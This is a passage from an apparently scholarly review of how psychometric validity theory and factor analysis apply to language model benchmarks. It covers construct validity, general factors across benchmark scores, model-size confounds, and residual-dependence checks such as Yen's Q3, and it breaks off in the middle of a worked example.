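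Psychologists now call a test's agreement with related measures convergent evidence, and its lack of agreement with unrelated measures discriminant evidence. The results for θ from Hofmann and colleagues and from Li and colleagues are convergent evidence. Interpreting θ as mathematical ability would also need discriminant evidence, such as weaker agreement with tests that require no mathematics.

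In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, which resembles finding a strong factor in benchmark data, an investigator builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and a test of similarities all load on one large factor, while reaction time, line bisection and a test of touch do not. The investigator decides that the factor is skill with words. Any name for the factor is also a prediction about tests that nobody has tried yet. Further evidence at first supports this one, since people with low scores have trouble expressing their ideas and misread complicated directions. But then a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the examiner explains in mime, turns out to load strongly on the same factor, so skill with words no longer looks like the right description.

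Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much a test measures its construct, rather than just declare the test valid. Suppose that creativity by definition does not depend on knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is then unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%. Creativity's share would then lie between 36% and 84%. Researchers could set similar limits on the share of reasoning in θ if they had a separate measure of recall.

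Under this account, anyone who interprets θ as reasoning would first have to publish a network, stating which other results should rise with θ and which should not. Cronbach and Meehl add that people who reject the network are free to reject the validation too. A researcher who thinks reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems will not accept evidence from a network in which it means getting mathematics questions right.

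### Messick and Kane's argument-based view

In 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick shifted attention from the construct to the conclusions people draw from scores. He regarded validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support those conclusions and the actions based on them. Michael Kane later refined this view into a method in which researchers set out the reasoning that leads from answers to decisions, then test its weakest assumptions. The 2014 Standards take a similar approach, as do Truong and Koyejo, who require a warrant and backing for each claim about ability.

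Suppose a school chooses a model as a mathematics tutor because it has a high θ on a short GSM8K test. Its argument has four steps:

| Step | What the school assumes |
|---|---|
| From answers to θ | The scoring is correct and the statistical model fits |
| From the short test to all of GSM8K | The questions asked represent the rest |
| From GSM8K to other school mathematics | The model can solve problems in other formats and on other topics |
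| From solving problems to tutoring | A model that solves problems well also teaches well |

A scoring error on the first Open LLM Leaderboard penalised wordy models on GSM8K, so ability (θ) could not be soundly inferred from the scored answers. Even if θ were accurate, we would need evidence from actual lessons to conclude that a model that solves problems well can also tutor.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, credits Kane's approach with avoiding the question of whether constructs really exist. He also reports the objection that it makes validity so broad, by including ethics and practical consequences, that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. He himself criticizes the approach for giving little help in working out what an abstract construct such as reasoning is. Kane held that conclusions about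 theoretical constructs usually need the support of a nomological network.

### Borsboom's causal account

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much shorter definition, which Truong and Koyejo follow. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Researchers should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature moves the mercury, whether or not its readings correlate with ice-cream sales.

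For θ, this would mean finding a property that differs between language models and explaining how it makes some of them answer more questions correctly. If researchers could strengthen the property in a single model, its answers should improve in the way the explanation predicts. High correlations between θ and other benchmarks would not be enough to show that θ measures such a property.

Federiakin describes good test development as a search for the cause of the answers, but he also recommends treating latent variables as compact summaries of data. These views are in tension because a summary of a model's answers cannot have caused them. If θ is only a summary, it may still predict well, but under the causal account it does not measure anything.

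### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben recommends Cronbach and Meehl's account for current research on language models. He considers the causal account too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers studying models' internal workings have found components linked to narrow topics, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but have not reliably linked components to anything as broad as reasoning. A supporter of the causal account could conclude that nobody should talk about measuring models' abilities, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because words such as "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

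His procedure starts with the network, which he would take from an established theory of human abilities. Researchers then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Two independently built benchmarks for the same task should agree closely. A weighted average of scores on several tasks gives a reasoning score. This score should correlate with other abilities as the network predicts, for example positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence.

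Borsboom and colleagues object that relations alone can identify few psychological terms, if any. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks have been sparse because testing the same people on many constructs is difficult, whereas giving a language model another benchmark is easy. This is an advantage, but more benchmarks may not solve the problem. If larger models are better at both reasoning and recalling what they have read, both abilities would correlate with much the same benchmarks, and a network of correlations might not show which of them a test measured. Researchers would need tasks on which the two abilities lead to different results.

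Freiesleben also cites research suggesting that relations between terms can capture their meaning. This research helps define "reasoning", but it does not show that a given set of scores measures reasoning.

Borsboom and colleagues also hold that no correlation, however large, establishes validity. Freiesleben accepts that a network's fit to the data does not prove that a cause exists. But if a cause exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so a network that describes it correctly has to fit the data. If there is no such cause, he thinks a good fit still gives some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. People usually draw a stronger conclusion than this from the statement that a model can reason.

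Another difficulty arises when the data and the network disagree. Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the network is wrong about language models, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for designing them are still immature. But researchers could protect any network by blaming the tests. Cronbach and Meehl limit this defense by holding that someone who keeps getting negative results can no longer maintain that the test measures the construct.

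The network is the most useful starting point for θ because researchers who use it must say what they mean by the ability. It cannot replace the other two accounts, and Freiesleben himself describes a proposal to treat all three as complementary. Someone choosing a tutor by test scores still has to justify using those scores to predict how good the lessons will be. Someone who says that a model solves problems by reasoning rather than recall is making a causal claim and needs evidence about how the model produces its answers.

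### Sampling a domain or measuring a cause

Federiakin traces the difference between benchmarks and psychological tests to two theories of measurement. In the causal theory, a table's length causes the reading on a ruler, while in what he calls representativism, the reading represents the length. A representativist test needs items that cover every aspect of a skill, or at least a representative sample of those aspects. Benchmark authors rarely discuss which theory they follow, but Federiakin infers that they are representativists from the enormous number of questions they use. They can ask thousands of questions because language models don't get tired.

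This works badly for constructs such as mathematical reasoning, which people can use in infinitely many situations, because no one can show that a set of questions, however large, represents them all. Adding questions of the same kind reduces the standard error but doesn't cover the missing kinds. A test developer with a theory of what causes correct answers can use fewer questions, because the theory identifies which features of a question matter. Developing the theory takes much more work than writing many versions of one question with different details.

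Sampling a domain is also common in education and is sometimes the right method. A teacher who wants to know how many of 500 assigned words a pupil can spell can test a random 50 without any theory of spelling. Cronbach and Meehl called this content validity. It applies when people accept a defined set of questions as what they want to measure. Researchers can similarly treat GSM8K as a sample of grade-school word problems, but they need more evidence if they use the results to describe reasoning in general.

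### How benchmarks define what they measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, counted how often benchmark authors define and justify what they measure. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them further to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each benchmark worked.

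| What the authors did | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Treated it as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some questions because the data were easily available | 39.3% |
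| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Most benchmark papers define their construct, which suggests that Federiakin is a little too pessimistic. His main complaint, though, is that many papers describe the trait in only "a couple of sentences", and a description that short could still count as a definition. Bean and colleagues also judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, so about 41% of all the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition.

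The 53.4% figure for validity evidence is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only about a third of the articles compared their benchmark with other benchmarks of similar abilities, which is the simplest way to start building a network.

The sampling figures suggest that many benchmarks are inadequate even as samples of a domain. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that keeps the arithmetic simple because calculators aren't allowed. A model's results on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, and adding more AIME questions would not help.

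These percentages are approximate, and a difference of a few points between them means little. One expert made the main judgements about most articles. When two experts separately reviewed a random sample of 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

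Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, more closely. Its creators describe the problems as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability" and attribute their difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they find the connection to logical reasoning less clear and recommend finding out how much each skill contributes. They also note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some models had seen the original questions in training.

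### Psychology's own record

Psychologists often fail to meet these standards. Cronbach and Meehl complained in 1955 that many tests had no validation, or had only "a finespun network of rationalizations" in its place. More than 60 years later, Schimmack concluded in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. In a blog post, *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019), he adds that researchers often confuse validity with reliability, which is the consistency of scores. An intelligence test based on hair length would give very consistent scores without measuring intelligence. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that θ agreed closely between random halves of a benchmark, which is evidence of reliability but does not establish validity.

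Bandalos (2018) notes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that no definition of validity is acceptable to all the psychologists who debate it. She also warns against the nominalistic fallacy, the mistake of thinking we understand something because we have named it.

Borsboom (2006) discusses the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality. Some psychologists regard these traits as biological tendencies that cause behaviour. Part of the evidence came from principal component analysis, which computes weighted sums of test scores. Borsboom points out that a weighted sum depends on the scores and so cannot cause them. The traits may have a biological basis, but this analysis cannot show it.

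The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor. Freiesleben notes that most psychologists accept the factor as a coherent description of the correlations but debate whether it corresponds to anything real. Those who think it does can point out that it appears in many different sets of tests and predicts success at school and work.

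The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such correlations do not require a general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated elements, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 elements. If all elements matter equally, the tests will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. A one-factor model with a loading of 0.71 for every test will fit these correlations almost perfectly, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The factor would also predict performance on new tests that draw on the same elements, even though no general ability produced the correlations.

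Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that a factor can explain differences between people without describing a process inside any one person.

Psychological tests and benchmarks therefore differ mostly in degree. Both fields have measures with weak definitions and little validity evidence, and both rely on factors whose causes are disputed. Psychology and education have the advantage of published standards for judging a test and decades of research on how human abilities relate to one another. Benchmark authors could follow the same standards, and some already meet parts of them.

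Developers who build benchmarks from human tests cannot assume that the evidence supporting those tests also applies to language models. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks draw on human exams or other existing sources. A language model may be able to answer from memory a question that students can answer only by reasoning. Under the Standards, anyone who gives a test to a new group has to judge whether the existing evidence still applies. The evidence about how test takers reach their answers usually does not apply to language models.

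## What the general factor across benchmarks stands for

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. When researchers fit a factor model to the scores, they usually find a general factor, a single factor on which all or nearly all the benchmarks load. It resembles the factor that psychologists associate with general intelligence, and researchers disagree about it in much the same way. Some interpret it as a general ability, while others suspect it mostly reflects model size.

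### Why positive correlations yield a general factor

Positive correlations produce a general factor almost automatically. Principal component analysis, for example, looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. If every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, this sum has to give every benchmark a positive weight. The amount of variation it captures also follows from the correlations. If p benchmarks all correlate at r with one another, its share of the total variation is

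(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores on 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79 and found that the first component captured 79% of the variation. If every pair of benchmarks had correlated at exactly 0.79, the first component would have captured 81%. The 79% figure therefore adds little to the average correlation, and neither number shows why the benchmarks correlate.

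The general factor across benchmarks could reflect a general capacity for solving problems. It could also arise because tests draw on overlapping sets of small elements, as in Thomson's account. Or skills might help one another develop, which psychologists call mutualism. For instance, better reading could improve results on maths word problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the statistical pattern "psychometric g" and a single capacity that causes it "psychological g". People who favour the overlap or mutualism explanations accept psychometric g but deny psychological g.

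Krakauer adds explanations that apply only to language models. Developers train them on much the same internet text and try to improve their results on well-known benchmarks. Later models are also better than earlier ones at nearly everything.

### How many factors researchers have found

Early studies found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks, and named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for the largest part of the shared variance, 33%. It correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The factor model fitted poorly, as they expected with so few language models.

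In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 language models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard on 12 tests. They tried to sort the tests into separate abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model of that kind fitted acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. In the paper's subtitle, Ilić and Gignac ask whether the results indicate general intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skills that a language model has acquired.

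In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) focused more on prediction. They reduced the benchmark scores of 77 models to three principal components, which captured 97% of the variation. The first component alone captured about 80%. Ruan and colleagues treated the components as a space of capabilities that model families share, and proposed that the families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability.

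These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlates 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and correlated factors may share a more general factor. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu notes that the paper used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component that captures more variation than one average benchmark. Many components of purely random data would pass that test. Parallel analysis is stricter and keeps only components larger than those found in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks.

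### Kearns's argument that the factor reflects size

Larger language models usually perform better, and the number of parameters predicts the improvement fairly well. People have no equivalent of this variable, so factor models designed for human tests leave it out. Kearns (2025) argues in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that these factor models therefore wrongly treat size as an ability.

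Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 models from the second leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. The largest accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and 15 of the 19 tasks loaded more heavily on it than on any other factor. Scores on this factor rose with the logarithm of model size along an S-shaped curve that explained 47.4% of their variance.

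He then predicted each task score from size alone and correlated the parts of the scores that size did not explain. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

His proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, adds size to the factor model. Each ability becomes

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

where w is how strongly the ability depends on size. Kearns also converts the scores to an unbounded scale, after allowing for guessing, because performance rises with size along a curve and not a straight line. The table compares the models with and without size on the converted scores.

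| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| Share of shared variance, three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

CFI and RMSEA measure how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations, and both are slightly better without size. One likely reason is that the model with size must also reproduce the relation between size and each of the 19 tasks. AIC and BIC measure how probable a model makes the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and both are clearly better with size. This shows that size helps to predict scores, but it would do so whether it took the place of a general ability or produced one.

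Kearns concludes that the general factor is "illusory" and that including size reveals this. But the last row of the table indicates that the dominant factor broke up because he converted the scores. In the original scores, that factor had 72% of the shared variance. In the converted scores, the largest factor had only 41%, even without size in the model, and adding size hardly changed the shares. The three factors that replaced the dominant one all rise with size, so they probably correlate with one another, and a general factor could still account for those correlations.

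Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out each task in turn and estimating abilities from the other 18. He fitted the relation between those abilities and scores on the missing task using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for principal components like those of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for size alone. The gain over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task, Temporal sequences. Even a clear gain would not have shown that size was responsible, because his model also replaced components with factors.

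### Size as a cause of ability

A cause of an ability correlates with the ability. For example, training makes athletes fitter, and fitness improves their results in running, swimming and cycling. If hours of training predict these results, the results will correlate less strongly among athletes who train equally long. That doesn't show that fitness is an illusion or the same thing as hours of training.

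Size could affect language models in the same way, by raising a general ability that then raises many scores. It could also raise each score separately, with no general ability involved. In either case, the largest factor would rise with size, and correlations would fall when researchers control for size. Kearns's two main findings therefore fit both explanations. In his formula, size contributes to abilities, though he says that his data do not support causal conclusions.

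Other results in the thesis suggest that the factor is more than size. Size leaves about half of the differences in factor scores unexplained. Among models of equal size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others, with a remaining correlation of 0.48. Predicting the missing tasks from size alone also gave about three times the error of predicting them from the estimated abilities. These results don't establish that the part size doesn't explain is a general ability, since some models may have trained on more or better text.

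*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds this view into its formula, which treats a model's abilities as the sum of two parts. One part depends on the model's size and the amount of training text. The other is shared by every model in a family, such as Llama 3, and represents how efficiently the family's design turns those resources into performance. A model can therefore have a high ability because it is large or because its developers used a good method.

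### The bifactor model

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the six benchmarks of the second leaderboard. They compared six possible structures, fitting each to many random subsets of the questions because the full set was too large.

| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
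| Independent factors | Six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor | A single ability behind all the answers | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | Six abilities that correlate because a general one influences them all | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities that may correlate in any pattern | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
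| Correlated bifactor | A general ability plus six specific ones that may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A lower RMSEA means a better fit. AUC is calculated on answers left out of the fitting. It is the chance that the statistical model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Independent factors fit worst, which confirms that the benchmarks share something. The correlated bifactor model fits best but predicts new answers poorly, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model for its balance of fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation. It is barely better than the hierarchical model, so the numbers alone are not enough to show how the general ability relates to the others.

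In the bifactor model, every question depends on the general factor and on one specific factor for its benchmark:

P(correct) = logistic(a_g θ_g + a_s θ_s − b)

Here θ_g is the language model's general ability, θ_s is its specific ability on that benchmark, and a_g and a_s are the question's discriminations on these two abilities. The factors do not correlate, so each specific factor contains only what the questions in one benchmark share beyond the general factor.

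Two models can get the same score on one benchmark with different combinations of abilities. Suppose that every question has both discriminations equal to 1 and b = 0. Model A has a general ability of 1 and no specific advantage on GPQA, the science benchmark. Model B has a general ability of 0 and a specific advantage of 1 on GPQA. Both will answer 73% of the GPQA questions correctly. On MATH, where neither has a specific advantage, Model A will get 73% and Model B 50%.

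Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor changes with model size, controlling for the type of training and for who submitted the model. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase of 1.05 in the general factor, 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro and 0.13 in the one specific to MATH. The other four factors changed by less than 0.1 in either direction.

The slope for the general factor had a reliability of 0.97. This number is easy to misread as a correlation between size and ability, but it measures how stable the slope is:

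reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope)

A reliability of 0.97 means the slope of 1.05 varied with a standard deviation of about 0.18. For ordinary benchmark scores, a similar measure was only 0.53, because the effect of model size varied much more with the benchmark, the contributor and the model type.

The general factor rises with size, as Kearns found, but it also depends on training. Among models of the same size, those tuned for a specific domain had a general factor 1.16 lower, a larger difference than for a tenfold reduction in size. If the factor only reflected size, the type of training should make no difference among models of the same size. This evidence is observational, and Hardy and colleagues warn that the leaderboard's records of how contributors trained their models are of unknown quality.

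They also suggest that greater size does little for complex reasoning, because the factors specific to GPQA and BBH hardly rise with size. This doesn't follow, since any reasoning that GPQA shares with the other benchmarks belongs to the general factor, which does rise with size. A flat GPQA factor shows only that larger models have no advantage on GPQA beyond their general one.

### Ranking models by the general factor

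When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, the order correlated 0.86 with the original leaderboard. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, while about 90% of the models in the top tenth and 64% of those in the bottom 1% stayed in their groups.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that noise has a large effect on the top positions, but some of the change in ranking may come from how the leaderboard weights its benchmarks. Its average gives IFEval, which tests instruction following, the same weight as each of the other five. In their results, a format associated with instruction tuning went with a 1.82 rise in the IFEval factor and a 0.22 fall in the general factor. A model could therefore have reached the top 1% by following instructions unusually well, then dropped out when only the general factor counted. Following instructions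 is a useful skill, so someone choosing an assistant might prefer the original ranking.

The method may also account for some of the general factor's strength. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate general factors and that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models. They also found that answers to different questions remained associated under every structure they tried, which violates local independence.

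### Evidence from newer models

Models newer than those on the Open LLM Leaderboard also show a strong general factor. Zhu used results from July 2026 published by Artificial Analysis, an independent organisation that tests all models in the same way. The main analysis covered 96 configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu found one factor using parallel analysis. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance.

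Developers rarely publish the size of their strongest models, so Zhu examined release dates instead. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the main factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true drop may be zero. Release date stands for the better data, larger size and improved training that newer models tend to have, so Zhu says that the trend includes real progress.

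Zhu also tested whether a general score is enough to predict results on four of the benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that a model carries out in many steps with software tools. A plain average of scores on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in these four, and three factors explained slightly more, 81%.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76. The scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so this is not independent confirmation.

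In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same subject category and 0.68 between those in different ones. The gap would have to be larger to be evidence that the categories measure separate abilities. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* reports that correlations are higher when the results span several years, because old and new models differ on almost every task.

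Krakauer thinks the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It captured only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. But with four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would give about 60% on average, and Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a change. His analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks is more informative. Removing the date trend reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive.

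A high percentage can also come from the formula used to calculate it. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested 29 recent models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. They report that a general factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variance, but they calculated this from a model with only one factor, so it could not have revealed any others. With 428 questions, the formula would give 98% even if every question had a loading of just 0.3. Their comparison of subjects is better evidence for a general factor. Ability estimates from four subjects correlated between 0.81 and 0.87 with the overall estimate, although the overall estimate includes the questions from those subjects.

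### Related models counted as separate

Statistical methods usually assume that each row of the data is an independent case, but many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of the same base models. Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication.

Suppose a leaderboard has 4,000 entries, with 40 versions of each of 100 base models, and the scores of versions with the same base correlate at 0.5. The 4,000 entries then estimate the average score about as precisely as 195 independent models would. Standard errors calculated as if the entries were independent will be about 4.5 times too small.

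Including related models can also change the factors. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the second component was only borderline significant. It combined strong results on multi-step tasks with weak results on vision and perhaps mathematics, and was named for Anthropic's Claude models, which typically show this profile. Adding more versions of Claude to the data would probably make the component larger, even though no model's abilities had changed.

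Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591 by removing redundant models. Kearns kept every entry with complete results. Hardy and colleagues included an effect for each contributor, which only partly accounts for redundancy because different contributors can submit versions of the same base model. The family term in Cai and colleagues' formula addresses this more directly.

Removing duplicates can strengthen the general factor. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, the sample shrank from 96 to 89 and the main factor's share of the shared variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Converting the scores to an unbounded scale also raised the share, to 91.8%, but a similar conversion broke up the dominant factor in Kearns's data. The positive correlations are much more stable than any particular percentage.

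### Differences between models and processes within them

A factor describes how models differ from one another. It need not describe a process inside any one model, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued about people. Two benchmark scores can rise together across models while a change within one model raises one score and lowers the other.

A small model might score 30 on coding and 40 on general knowledge, and a large one 70 and 80. Extra training on code might then raise either model's coding score by 10 points and lower its knowledge score by 10. A factor analysis of many such models would still find a strong general factor, because the gap between small and large models on both tests is much larger than the effect of the extra training.

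Something like this happened to Amber-6.7B, whose answers on TruthfulQA got worse during training while its overall ability estimate rose. Hardy and colleagues' results suggest another possible trade-off. The format associated with a higher IFEval factor was also associated with a 1.03 lower factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long narratives. However, they compared different entries rather than following one model through training.

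Psychologists can't retrain a person or remove one component of a mind to see which test scores fall, but researchers can do both with language models. If one change inside a model raised or lowered all its benchmark scores roughly in proportion to their loadings on the general factor, the factor would correspond to something in that model. If each change affected only a few benchmarks, the factor might still rank models well, but it would not explain how any of them answers a question.

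## How residual dependence is detected

Local independence is the assumption that equally able test takers' answers to different items are unrelated. If it fails, the items have residual dependence. Analysts commonly look for this with Yen's Q3, which correlates the statistical model's prediction errors on two items, or with modification indices, which estimate how much the model's fit would improve if it let two items be related.

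### Yen's Q3

The psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced Q3 in 1984. Analysts calculate and use it as follows:

1. They fit an item response model and estimate θ for each language model.
2. They use the fitted formula to calculate each language model's chance of answering each item correctly.
3. They subtract that chance from the actual answer, scored 1 or 0. If the chance was 70%, the residual is 0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one.
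4. For each pair of items, they correlate the two sets of residuals across all the language models. This correlation is the pair's Q3.
5. They subtract the average Q3 of all pairs, which gives the adjusted Q3.
6. They compare the adjusted Q3 with a threshold, often 0.2 or 0.3, and read the items in any pair that exceeds it.

When Q3 for two items is positive, language models that do better than expected on one item tend to do better than expected on the other, and when it is negative, they tend to do worse than expected on the other.

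The fifth step is there because estimating θ pushes the average below zero. Maximum likelihood in the Rasch model makes the expected and observed numbers of correct answers equal, so each language model's residuals add up to zero. A sum that is always zero has no variance. If the residuals of n items all have variance v, and their average correlation is r, then

variance of the sum = nv + n(n − 1)vr = 0

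and therefore r = −1/(n − 1). This is −0.11 for ten items and −0.01 for 100. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes Yen as giving the same value for the average to expect under local independence. But the calculation above never assumes local independence, so the average comes out near −1/(n − 1) whether or not the assumption holds.

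*Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* reports Q3 values for a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer. The average Q3 was −0.016, close to the −0.019 that the formula gives, but the adjusted Q3 for one pair of items, about numbness at rest and numbness during activity, was 0.70.

The threshold is largely a convention. *A Q3-Based Permutation Test for Assessing Local Independence* (2016) points out that Q3 has no known sampling distribution, which makes a cut-off such as 0.2 arbitrary. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) used simulations to look for a better rule in *Critical Values for Yen’s Q3*. According to *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions*, they found no single critical value for every test, but a value of about 0.2 above the average was reasonably stable. Practice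 still varies. In *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), the developers of a physics test looked more closely at pairs with adjusted values of 0.24 and −0.23. The chiropractic survey had unadjusted values from −0.37 to 0.26, and its authors saw no violation.

A fixed threshold also isn't adjusted for the number of test takers. Correlations between the residuals of unrelated items vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of test takers. With 4,000 independent language models, the standard deviation is 0.016, so a Q3 of 0.2 is far larger than would be expected by chance. With 48 test takers, it is 0.14, and about one unrelated pair in six would fall outside ±0.2.

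In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a language model's responses, and treated each criterion as an item. They had only 48 responses to each prompt, so they simulated data that satisfied local independence exactly and analyzed it in the same way as the real data. They then set the threshold for residual dependence at the value that only 5% of the simulated results exceeded. When they tested a pair of criteria, they estimated ability without either one, so that no verdict influenced the prediction they compared it with.

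Low Q3 values for every pair of items do not prove that the items are locally independent. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies item response theory to university grades, describes Q3 as a necessary but not sufficient check. For example, the residuals of two items might be positively correlated among weak language models and negatively correlated among strong ones, so the overall correlation could be close to zero.

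### An example with a preference for "Yes" or "No"

Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is "Yes" for five and "No" for five. Half of the language models lean towards "Yes" and half towards "No". Each is right 90% of the time on questions whose answer matches its preference and 10% of the time on the rest, so each has an expected accuracy of 50%. A Rasch model therefore gives every language model the same ability estimate, θ, and a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

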